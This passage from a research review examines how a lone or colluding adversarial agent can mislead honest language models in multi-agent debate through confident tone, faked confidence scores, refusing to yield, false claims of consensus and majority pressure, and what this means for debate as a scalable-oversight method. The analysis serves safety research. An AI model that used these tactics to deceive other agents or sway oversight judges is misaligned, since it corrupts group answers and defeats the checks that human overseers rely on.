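An argument can also become less persuasive when another model retells it. Zhao and colleagues had one model persuade a second, which then tried to persuade a third. In one chain on factual questions, the original persuader convinced the third model in 54.2% of cases directly, but in only 19.6% through a weaker intermediary. On matters of opinion, the intermediary sometimes made no difference or helped slightly. In one chain, the success rate was 65.5% with the intermediary and 63.9% without it. This suggests that in a debate about facts, an honest agent persuaded by the adversary may be poor at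 persuading others. The protocol weakens this protection because every agent usually also reads the adversary's own message.

### When persuasive debaters help a judge

Amayuelas and colleagues took the idea of choosing the most persuasive draft from research in which persuasion was supposed to help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and the judge found the truth more often when the debaters were more persuasive. This research addresses scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

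The two findings are compatible because the debates differ in which side's arguments get stronger. In Khan and colleagues' design, each answer has an advocate, so optimising the debaters for persuasiveness strengthens the case for the correct answer as well as the case against it. An adversary that chooses or learns its arguments strengthens only its own side. The honest agents have no comparable training, and they can stop defending the correct answer once they begin to doubt it.

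The listeners also differ. A judge starts without an answer to defend and chooses between two cases, while honest agents in a multi-agent debate have already answered, often correctly, and both argue and judge. When one of them is persuaded to abandon a correct answer, the group loses a vote for that answer and an agent that was arguing for it. When a judge chooses wrongly, the honest debater's case remains intact for anyone who reads the transcript later.

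The one-sided improvement is probably the more important of these two differences. The judge in Agarwal and Khanna's uneven contest also had no answer of its own, but it often chose the false answer. So a neutral judge does not seem to be enough when one side argues much better than the other and nobody can reply.

Some evidence suggests that the truth has an advantage when both sides have equally skilled advocates. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, GPT-4o gave up 85% of its wrong answers under persuasion towards the correct answer, compared with 51% of its right answers under misleading persuasion. But models are probably less sure of their wrong answers, which would make those easier to change whatever the argument. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from the arguments being true.

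Later research on judged debate has been less encouraging. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, chose expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. A much weaker judge then answered under several conditions:

| What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
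| A debate in which each expert kept its answer | 49.2% |
| Both experts' cases, written independently | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the experts could change their minds | 62.1% |

A judge who tossed a coin between the two experts' answers would be right half the time, so the rise in accuracy from 19.6% to 49.2% means that, on average, debate helped only by narrowing the options to two. It didn't help the judge choose between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets, accuracy after debate was below 50% for every combination of judge and experts. Judges did better on average when the two experts made their cases independently than when they exchanged arguments. Even the cooperative discussion did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger expert, which would have been right 64.6% of the time.

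Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges with one of the two pairs of experts. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with the cooperative discussion, but the stronger ones did about three points better with debate. Persuasive debaters may help only a judge who can follow the dispute. This could partly explain why their result differed from Khan and colleagues', although the tasks and models also differed.

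The experts in this study argued for answers they had reached themselves, so the one defending the wrong answer was mistaken rather than lying. Sincere mistakes may be harder for a judge to spot than lies. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argue more convincingly for positions that match their prior beliefs, at least on questions of opinion. An adversary defending an answer it would not otherwise give could therefore be at a disadvantage, which may partly explain why untrained adversaries do much less damage than trained ones.

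Cooperative discussion would not protect against an adversary. Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts argue in good faith, and say that a dishonest expert would threaten their procedure about as much as it would threaten ordinary debate. When the experts reached agreement, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. If an adversary persuaded the other expert, the judge would therefore almost always accept its answer.

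## How confidence and refusal to yield affect the others

An adversary in a debate usually writes in a confident tone, reports a high confidence score if the protocol requires one, and keeps its answer in every round. Any of these habits could sway the honest agents. The habits can occur separately, since a model can argue forcefully and then concede in the next round, or keep an answer that it rates at only 60 out of 100. To show that one habit matters, an experiment has to vary it and hold the others fixed.

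### A confident tone

Agarwal and Khanna had one debater argue neutrally for a true answer and another argue forcefully for a false one, and they instructed the second to show no hint of doubt. Each of five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, played both debaters and the judge. Both debaters had to keep to a word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words.

The simplest result is the *override rate*, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. This counts a hesitant mistake the same as a confident one, so Agarwal and Khanna also calculated a *confidence-weighted override rate*:

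(judge's confidence, summed over the questions it got wrong) ÷ (judge's confidence, summed over all questions).

The judge's confidence on each question is its own rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5 and multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to the more likely of the two verdicts. In the paper's example, the judge picks the false answer with a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92, so its confidence is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

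Suppose this is the judge's only mistake in four questions, which gives a plain override rate of 25%. If its confidence on each of the other three is 0.4, the weighted rate is 0.736 ÷ 1.936, or 38%, because the judge was surest when it was wrong. If its confidence on each of the other three is 0.9, the weighted rate is 21%. A judge with the same confidence on every question has a weighted rate equal to its plain rate, however low that confidence is. Agarwal and Khanna take a high weighted rate as a sign that the judge was sure of its mistakes, but it can also mean that the judge was unsure and often wrong.

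Most of the models had their lowest weighted rates when each side had 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. It also rose again for a small Llama model and Granite 8B at 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little information and very long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Phi-4 was one of the two largest models, but it often reported high confidence even when it was wrong.

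The false answer was always the forceful one, and no judge saw the same false answer in neutral wording, so these results don't show that the forceful tone misled the judges.

Becker and colleagues compared different wordings of the same false claim. For each question, a model wrote a plain false statement and then rewrote it in eight styles, including clickbait, propaganda, rumour and conspiracy theory. A single agent read one version and answered the question. Depending on the style, the rewriting multiplied the odds of an error by between 0.67 and 1.28. An agent that is wrong half the time after reading the plain statement would be wrong between 40% and 56% of the time after reading a restyled version.

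The content of the passage mattered much more. Accuracy was 20 to 44 percentage points lower after a relevant false passage than after a relevant true one. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that irrelevant false passages lowered one model's accuracy on moral questions by 19 points.

But the eight styles differ more in genre than in how certain the writer sounds. The plain statement presumably expressed no doubt either, so the test doesn't measure the effect of hedging.

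*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested how the certainty of a message affects a model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions that it otherwise almost never got wrong, each after reading a short note that named a wrong option. The note either stated the answer flatly or said that it was probably right but that the writer was not sure. The flat wording raised the error rate by 16 points more than the hedged wording did, and by 27 points more when a persuasive false explanation followed. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the wording must have caused these differences. The averages include notes signed by a professor or the session's organiser, which misled the model more than notes from "another participant", so tone may matter less when an ordinary debater writes the message.

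This was one model, but *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found a similar pattern in 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, where a user offered an opinion about the answer. Of the eight kinds of framing tested, whether the user was "very sure" or "not very sure" was among the most influential. The unsure version persuaded the models least, whether the opinion was right or wrong.

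Presenting a wrong opinion as shared had an even stronger effect. When the user said what "we" think and asked what "we" think the answer is, accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%. Some of the drop may come from the question itself, since a model could take it as a request to repeat the opinion. But the effect of shared framing may also help explain why the insider that Ju and colleagues trained learned to announce that the group had already agreed.

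The results on tone are consistent with each other if hedging makes a message much less influential, while forceful language adds little to a flat statement. It makes sense to give hedged claims less weight when the other agents are honest, because an honest agent that expresses doubt is probably more likely to be wrong. An adversary can avoid this loss of influence by never expressing doubt.

Tone may have less effect in a debate than in these experiments, because an honest agent can usually see its own earlier reasoning. Ni tested this on harder questions that the model had first answered correctly. When the model couldn't see its earlier reasoning, it ended up wrong in 27.6% of cases after another participant simply asserted a wrong answer, and in 40.2% after the participant also argued for it. When it could see its reasoning, these figures fell to 1.9% and 20.5%. An adversary in a debate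 therefore probably needs an argument as well as a confident assertion. Seeing its own reasoning also made the model harder to correct. A bare note with the right answer fixed 80.2% of its wrong answers when it couldn't see that reasoning, but only 23.3% when it could.

### A stated confidence score

Asking agents for confidence scores could affect both the agent that gives the score and the agents that read it.

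Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, studied how giving a confidence score affects the agent that gives it. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then received up to four persuasive messages. In one version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. With these ratings, average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, although research on people suggests that expressing an attitude repeatedly makes it harder to change. Huang and colleagues conclude that asking for scores makes models give in sooner.

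The effect of asking for confidence scores varied a lot between models. Qwen 2.5-72B became less resistant under every persuasion strategy, by 6 to 25 points, and GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 points on average. Llama 3.2-3B mostly became more resistant, and so did Mistral 7B on the general and medical questions. Llama 3.2-3B was the smallest model and the quickest to give in, with 82.5% of its changes coming at the first persuasive message. That figure reflects how compliant the model is, but it is little evidence about the effect of the scores, since asking for them mostly helped this model.

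Huang and colleagues also found that a model's score tended to decline over several messages before it changed its answer, and that models with lower initial scores were more likely to change. This correlation may not be much use for predicting which agents will give in during a debate. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents' first-round scores on MMLU-Pro averaged 99.5 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong. Agents that later adopted a peer's answer after seeing it without an argument had started at 96.7 on average, and those that kept their own at 97.4. Nearly all the scores were close to 100, so they are little help in telling which agents are right or which will yield.

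Confidence scores can still influence the agents that read them. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), pairs of honest models attached a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each answer and were instructed to pay special attention to the scores. In most versions, the program first calibrated the scores, adjusting them to match how often the model was right.

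When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, calibrated confidence scores raised the pair's accuracy from 78.3% to 83.3%. Some of that gain could have come from the decision rule, which settled remaining disagreements in favour of the more confident debater rather than at random. But Llama's own final answers also improved, from 76.7% to 83.4%, so the scores seem to have affected the debate itself.

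The gain in accuracy depended on whether the confidence scores were calibrated. When GPT-4o-mini debated Phi-4 on the same questions, accuracy was 80.5% without scores, 80.1% with uncalibrated scores and 83.5% with calibrated ones. After one round of debate, there were 99 cases in which one debater was right, the other was wrong and their uncalibrated scores differed. The correct debater had the higher score in only 27 of them.

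Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found that letting agents see one another's confidence scores made no statistically significant difference to accuracy or agreement. Three different models debated logic puzzles in which they had to work out which characters tell the truth and which lie. The agents may have relied less on the scores because they could check each deduction, or because the scores were not calibrated. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that models may ignore confidence scores or use them badly, and trains agents to give accurate scores and take them into account.

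All the agents in these debates were honest, so the results don't show how much an adversary could gain by reporting a false score, such as 100. Calibration based on honest answers corrects a model's usual overconfidence but would not necessarily correct a deliberate lie. Lin and Hooi also tried computing the score from the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which is harder to fake. But a model instructed to answer B will probably assign B a high probability, so even this score could be misleading. A group that has learned to rely on scores may be easier for an adversary to mislead than one that ignores them.

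### Never changing one's answer

The evidence on refusal to yield comes mainly from a debate among honest agents. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* (Al Juboori, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), three models that can read images identified the crop and disease in 1,219 leaf photographs, first alone and then in two rounds of debate. An agent that changed its diagnosis had to name the peer that influenced it and cite new visual evidence.

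The table shows how often each model was right before the debate, how often it revised its diagnosis, and how often the other two models credited it with changing their minds.

| Model | Correct alone | Revised its diagnosis | Credited by Qwen | Credited by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 14.2% | 882 times | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 32.6% | 1.3% | 324 times | 122 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.3% | 57.8% | – | 145 times |

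Grok almost never changed its diagnosis and often persuaded Qwen to change its own. Al Juboori and colleagues describe Grok as among the least accurate of the three models and conclude that a confident model can sway its peers whether or not it is right. Their figures don't support this very well. Grok was well ahead of Qwen in accuracy and not far behind GPT-4.1, which was both the most accurate and the most persuasive. Qwen benefited from its peers' input. Its revisions corrected the diagnosis in 159 cases and introduced an error in 37, and its overall accuracy rose to 30.4%.

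GPT-4.1 credited Qwen with influencing it slightly more often than it credited Grok, even though Qwen revised its diagnosis on more than half of the images. If refusing to yield made an agent persuasive, Grok should have had the advantage. But Qwen was wrong more often, so it probably disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often and had more chances to persuade it. Grok's influence on Qwen is similarly hard to interpret because an agent that never concedes disagrees for longer and gets more chances to persuade. The counts also depend on the models' own reports of what influenced them, which may not be accurate.

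An agent can also mislead its peers without being stubborn. In an earlier test on 490 images, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version debated with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest of the three. The group's accuracy in identifying the crop fell from 82.0% to 79.0%. Al Juboori and colleagues attribute the drop to Sonnet persuading GPT-4.1 to abandon correct answers. Yet Sonnet revised its own diagnosis of the disease on more than a third of the images.

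Ju and colleagues' untrained adversary gives a better idea of how much refusing to yield could achieve alone. It never gave up its wrong answer, but it used ordinary arguments, and the group lost only 7.9 points, far less than with the trained insider. The study did not test a version that made the same arguments and then conceded, so even this loss may not have depended on the refusal.

A direct test would vary whether the adversary concedes while keeping its arguments the same. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) controls refusal to yield, though for a different problem. It makes some of the agents use one convention permanently and measures how large their share must be before the others adopt it. But neither convention is correct, so the other agents have no evidence to defend theirs.

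Of the three habits, a confident tone has the best evidence of causing persuasion, because the model's answers changed when Ni changed only the wording. Sharing scores can also change honest debaters' answers, at least when the scores are accurate and the instructions draw attention to them. For refusal to yield, the crop debate shows only a weak correlation. Refusal still helps an adversary by keeping its vote on the wrong answer and giving it another chance to argue in every round.

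## How the size of a wrong majority changes the pressure

The last honest agent to give in during the buffer-overflow debate may have been swayed by the arguments or by being outnumbered. To isolate the effect of numbers, researchers script the answers of several other participants, usually without reasons. The model under test reads these answers and then gives its own.

### The Asch design

The method comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who published his experiments in the 1950s. A participant joined a group of seven to nine people for what looked like a test of eyesight, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. The others were working for Asch. On some trials, they all gave the same obviously wrong answer before the participant's turn, and participants went along with them about 32% of the time. When one of the others gave the correct answer instead,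 the rate fell to about 5.5%.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran this design on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included a text version of the line test, science exam questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone, and only the questions it got right went on to the next stage. There it saw the same question again in a new conversation, below the answers of seven participants who had all chosen the same wrong option. The participants gave only a letter. The *conformity rate* is

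(trials in which the model gives the peers' wrong answer) ÷ (all scored trials on questions it had answered correctly alone).

A switch to some other wrong answer counts only in the denominator, so the rate measures movement towards the peers and not general confusion.

The models conformed in 13.3% of trials on average, and in 6.7% when told to explain their reasoning before answering. Both figures are well below Asch's 32%, although judging lines by eye and answering exam questions are too different for a close comparison. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed in 40.8% of trials without reasoning, and none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

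Larger models tended to conform less, but the trend was statistically clear only when the models reasoned first. Soffer and colleagues think size matters because larger models can solve more of the questions. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) supports this explanation with results from 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, models that were more accurate alone conformed less (a correlation of −0.64), while the number of parameters a model uses at a time made no difference. Large models may therefore still give in easily on questions that are hard for them.

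### Why another benchmark gives much higher rates

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions with six scripted peers. Its conformity rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly alone but gets wrong with the peers present. This includes wrong answers the peers didn't give.

In the simplest version, the six peers agree on a wrong answer to a single question. In another, called Trust, the model first reads five questions that the peers answered correctly, then sees them agree on a wrong answer. The table gives the conformity rate in both versions for some of the models.

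| Model | No history | Peers were right five times before |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |

Soffer and colleagues also included the first four models among the 12 they tested, and none of the four exceeded 16.9%. The choice of models therefore can't explain why the three small ones scored between 35% and 61% here. Repeated trust-building can't explain it either, because their rates were already that high without any history.

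The remaining differences are in the questions and how the models were run. Some BenchForm tasks were so hard that the models were close to guessing. GPT-4o, for example, got 34.6% right on a task with three options. A model that guesses correctly once will often guess wrongly the next time, whatever its peers do, and BenchForm counts this as conformity. BenchForm's peers also have names and endorse their answer in a short sentence, while those in the other study give only a letter. Finally, Weng and colleagues left some randomness in the models' answers, and Soffer and colleagues switched it off.

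Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested how much of this kind of effect depends on peers, using six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A plain request to double-check made the models abandon 10.3% of their correct answers. Six lines that each asserted the same wrong answer made them abandon 57.4% when every line was attributed to a numbered "person", and 66.5% when the lines had no speaker. These small models seem to have reacted mainly to the repetition of an answer in their input. The rates are high partly because the lines usually asserted the wrong option that the model itself considered most likely.

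A conformity rate depends heavily on how the experimenter words the prompt and chooses the questions. Comparisons between rates within one study are more reliable than any single rate.

The table's two columns allow one such comparison. Of the seven larger models in the full results, six conformed more when the peers had a record of correct answers, and Llama 3 70B conformed three times as often. All the models with fewer than ten billion parameters conformed less. An adversary that stays in a group over many questions might gain influence over larger models by being right most of the time, but it has no such record in a debate about a single question.

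### How many wrong peers it takes

Weng and colleagues also varied how many of the six peers shared an answer. In the Trust version, GPT-4o's conformity rate rose from 17.3% when three peers gave the wrong answer and three the right one to 37.9% when all six were wrong. In a test without history, the size of the majority mattered a lot for Qwen2 72B but hardly at all for Llama 3 70B.

The largest change in their results came in a version called Doubt, where Llama 3 70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six to three. In Doubt, the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. The model goes wrong by rejecting a correct majority that it has learned to distrust, so these figures don't measure pressure from a wrong majority.

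In the Trust version, when one of the six peers gave the correct answer, Qwen2 72B's conformity rate rose from about 30% to 39.9%, and Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 15.3% to 29.7%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a single dissenting opinion can make conformity worse. But this dissenter had answered the earlier questions wrong when the other five were right, so the models had good reason to distrust it, and its support may have counted against the correct answer.

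The peers in Hussain and Nielbo's study had no history. The table shows how often the study's 23 models abandoned a correct answer for the peers' answer. GPQA contains very hard science questions, and SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, with no answer options.

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
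| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

A single wrong peer had about half the effect of four on MMLU, and more than half on the other two sets, so each additional peer added less on average than the first. Some of the correct answers that models abandoned were probably lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo also looked only at answers that models had kept when facing one wrong peer, which the models are more likely to have known. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU.

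The effect also levels off in current models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models filled a gap in a sentence by choosing from four words, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten participants had all picked a word the model chose less often. If the model sometimes chose that word alone, one participant raised its share of the answers by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49. The first five participants accounted for nearly all of the increase.

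The participants had no effect when their word would have given the sentence a very different meaning from the model's own choice. These sentences have no single correct answer, so the results don't show how often the models would abandon a correct one. They do suggest that a majority's size matters mainly when the model already finds the majority's answer plausible. The agent that accepted 12 as the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 had read a written-out calculation as well as a claim of consensus, and the claim alone might not have persuaded it.

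### Opponents who argue

Unlike scripted peers, which mostly just state answers, agents in a debate defend them. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) varied the number of opponents in live four-round debates. A "belief box" is a part of an agent's prompt that lists its beliefs and how strongly it holds them. One target agent began with a strong belief in the correct answer, and its opponents all believed the same wrong answer. The prompts also told every agent to be very open-minded.

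The agent counts in this study exclude the target, so "three agents" means three against one. The table shows how often the target changed its belief. In the ethics cases, the question is whether someone broke a professional rule, and the "correct" side is the one that won an earlier argument about the case.

| Model | MMLU, 1 opponent | MMLU, 3 | Ethics, 1 | Ethics, 2 | Ethics, 3 | Ethics, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
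| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

On the ethics cases, Phi-4 changed its belief more often against four opponents than against one, while Llama 3.3 did so less often. On MMLU, all three models resisted three opponents better than one, although the difference for Llama 3.3 was not statistically significant. Bilgin and colleagues conclude that the size of the opposing group affects how often the target gives in. It does in their data, but the larger group was often less persuasive, contrary to what one would expect from peer pressure.

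The paper offers no clear explanation for the MMLU result. Several copies of a model defending the same false answer may give the target more errors to notice, or they may give inconsistent reasons. Votes without arguments can't backfire this way. Whatever the cause, adding opponents who argue doesn't reliably increase the pressure.

### Why one correct ally often fails to help

Asch's participants almost stopped conforming once a single other person gave the correct answer, but the models that Soffer and colleagues tested kept conforming at about the same rate. Their average conformity rate was 14.1% with one correct peer among the seven and 13.3% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

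The average combines small and large models, which react in opposite ways. The next table shows the rate for models answering without reasoning as more of the seven peers switch to the correct answer.

| Wrong peers : correct peers | Up to 4B parameters | 7B to 14B | 27B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 : 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 6 : 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 : 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
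| 4 : 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 : 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models conformed to the wrong majority a little less with each additional correct peer. Small and medium models hardly improved until the two sides were nearly equal, and most of them gave up the wrong answer only when it no longer had a majority. Soffer and colleagues compare this behavior to counting votes.

Vote counting would explain the contrast with people. Asch's participants could usually see which line was right, but the discomfort of standing alone probably helped keep them from saying so, and one ally removes that discomfort. A model may have no such discomfort, and if it counts votes, an ally who gives no reason adds only one vote against six.

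Hussain and Nielbo found that a correct dissenter did help. On MMLU, the conformity rate was 15.3% with one and 22.8% when all four peers were wrong. The two studies' results may differ because a single dissenter carries more weight among four peers than among seven, and because all of Hussain and Nielbo's models had at least 14 billion parameters. In both studies, the correct peer replaces a wrong one, so neither separates the effect of the ally's support from that of the smaller majority. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made little difference, which suggests that disagreement among the peers is not enough to protect the models.

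With reasoning, the models responded more gradually as the number of allies grew. But when four of the seven peers were correct, the two smallest models gave the minority's wrong answer more often with reasoning (9.9% of trials) than without it (3.5%). Some of those errors may have come from the models' own reasoning rather than the peers' influence.

Group labels also changed how often models conformed. Soffer and colleagues told some models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and marked every peer as Blue or Green. The conformity rate was 16.4% when all the wrong peers were Blue and 4.2% when they were all Green, although the colours meant nothing. Marking peers as AI or human, or by model family, also made the models conform more to their own group on average.

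A correct peer could even increase conformity. Averaged over the three kinds of label, the conformity rate rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and one peer from the other group gave the correct answer. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned first. The rate also rose, from 13.3% to 19.6%, when the wrong peers carried a label that claimed trustworthiness, such as "safety-aligned system", and the model had no label of its own. In an ordinary debate among copies of one model, the adversary looks like any other member, so labels would not help the honest agents discount its answer.

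### A lone adversary has to build its majority

In almost all of these experiments, the wrong side outnumbers the model from the start. Colluding agents can create the same situation deliberately. Promptfoo's *Healthcare Adversarial Consensus*, an entry in a catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems, summarises an experiment called *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, which used Grok 4 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. A panel of assistant agents advised a model playing a doctor. When enough assistants, typically four or more, colluded on the same harmful recommendation, the doctor followed it in up to 100% of cases. In some versions, however, a script made the doctor follow the consensus, so the highest figure may reflect the script more than pressure on the model.

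A lone adversary starts in the minority. Suppose both honest agents in a group of three begin with the correct answer. In the second round, each reads one correct answer and one wrong answer, and its own answer makes the count two to one in favour of the correct answer. If the adversary persuades one of them, the other faces two peers who agree on the wrong answer, as happened in the buffer-overflow debate. In a group of five, the adversary must persuade two agents before the remaining honest agents see a wrong majority among their peers, and in a group of nine it must persuade four.

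Being outnumbered puts a lone adversary at a disadvantage until it wins over enough peers. When three of seven peers were wrong, the models that answered without reasoning conformed in at most 3.5% of trials on average, even in the smallest size group. An adversary outnumbered six to one would presumably gain even less from its bare vote. It must therefore win its first converts mainly by argument, and numbers can help only later. This helps to explain why the insider that Ju and colleagues trained did so much more damage than an untrained adversary that declared the same wrong answers.

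Honest agents can also help the adversary by chance, when they choose its target answer on their own in the first round. Hard questions help the adversary in two ways, because more honest agents start out wrong and those that start out right are easier to sway.

An adversary may also be able to imitate a majority by repeating a wrong statement. Hu and Qu found that one wrong statement repeated several times could be more persuasive than the same statement from several different speakers. Their models were small, and no other peers were defending the correct answer. But the insider's message about the sum also combined repetition with a false claim of consensus.

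## A mathematical model of one agent that never changes its mind

A lone adversary gives the same answer in every round while the honest agents keep revising theirs. This repetition could gradually change their answers even if no single message persuades anyone. In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people in a group influence one another's opinions, and it covers this case. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to debates among language models.

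### The update rule

Each agent has a belief in the target answer, meaning the probability between 0 and 1 that it assigns to that answer. After every exchange of messages, an honest agent's belief becomes

γ × initial view + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × peers' average belief].

The agent's stubbornness, γ, is the weight of its initial belief in every round. The remaining weight, 1 − γ, goes to a mix of the agent's current belief, with weight α, and its peers' average belief, with weight 1 − α. Both γ and α lie between 0 and 1. The adversary's belief is always 1.

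Suppose an honest agent starts with a belief of 0, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. It has two peers, an honest agent at 0 and the adversary at 1, so their average is 0.5. The first agent's next belief is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2.

The rule does not include the agents' arguments. If one agent argues better than another, the model can represent this only by giving that agent more weight in the average.

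### Where the beliefs settle

In a group of *n* + 1 members who all read each other, one member is the adversary. The other *n* are honest and identical, start at 0, and give equal weight to each of their *n* peers.

Once the beliefs stop changing, every honest agent has the same belief *b*. Its peers are the adversary, at 1, and *n* − 1 honest agents at *b*, so their average is *b* + (1 − *b*)/*n*. The initial view contributes nothing because it is 0. Writing *u* for (1 − γ)(1 − α), the weight that peers get in total, the rule becomes

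*b* = (1 − γ)*b* + *u*(1 − *b*)/*n*,

which simplifies to

γ*b* = *u*(1 − *b*)/*n*.

The left side is the pull back towards the agent's initial view, and the right side is the adversary's pull. The belief settles where the two are equal:

*b* = *u* / (γ*n* + *u*).

The table gives results for α = 0, where agents give no separate weight to their current belief. Two exchanges correspond to a three-round debate because the agents answer alone in the first round.

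| Agents in the group | γ = 0.2, after two exchanges | γ = 0.2, in the end | γ = 0, after two exchanges | γ = 0, in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 1 |

A larger group permanently limits the adversary's influence when γ = 0.2, but when γ = 0 the honest agents converge fully to the adversary's position at any group size, because nothing ties them to their initial view. Their support for one another doesn't help, since they all drift together. Each exchange closes 1/*n* of the remaining distance to the adversary's position. The honest agents' belief reaches 0.9 after 4 exchanges in a group of three, 9 in a group of five and 20 in a group of ten.

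Long before language models debated, Ghaderi and Srikant (2012) showed in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* that a single stubborn agent eventually brings everyone to its opinion if nobody else is stubborn. In a fully connected group, the time this takes grows in proportion to the group's size. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) proved in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* that the stubborn agent also prevails when agents express random yes-or-no opinions instead of revealing their exact beliefs.

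### Delay and protection

So adding honest agents gives lasting protection only if they stay anchored to their own initial view. Otherwise it only delays the adversary, and in a short experiment it is easy to mistake one effect for the other. In a group of ten, the belief after two exchanges is 0.15 with γ = 0.2 and 0.21 with γ = 0, a difference that would be hard to detect in a small sample. But the belief eventually reaches 0.31 with γ = 0.2 and 1 with γ = 0. An experimenter who compared group sizes after three rounds would find that larger groups resist better in both cases, and would have to run the debate until the beliefs level off to tell the cases apart.

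In a system that always stops after three rounds, delay works as well as protection. The difference matters if the operator adds rounds or uses a consensus rule that keeps the debate going until the agents agree.

The formula also shows how much anchoring an honest agent needs to keep preferring the correct answer. Its belief in the target must stay below one half, assuming all its remaining belief is in the correct answer. With α = 0, this happens when γ is greater than one divided by the number of agents: a third for three agents, a fifth for five and a tenth for ten. The honest agents in the model are identical, so they all vote the same way, and a small change in γ near this threshold can switch all their votes from correct to wrong. Real agents differ, so the change should be more gradual.

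In an unanchored group, raising α, the weight an agent gives its current belief, only makes the agent give in more slowly. In an anchored group, it also lowers the final belief, because it reduces the peers' weight but leaves the initial view's weight unchanged. With γ = 0.2, raising α from 0 to 0.5 lowers the final belief in a group of five from 0.50 to 0.33.

### Two assumptions behind the benefit of size

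The calculation assumes that γ stays the same as the group grows, which may be wrong. In Ghaderi and Srikant's version, an agent's initial opinion counts as much as *K* of its peers, so its share of the total weight is *K*/(*n* + *K*) and shrinks with every peer that joins. The final belief in the target is then 1/(*K* + 1), whatever the size of the group. For example, if *K* = 1, the final belief is 0.5 in both a group of three and a group of a hundred.

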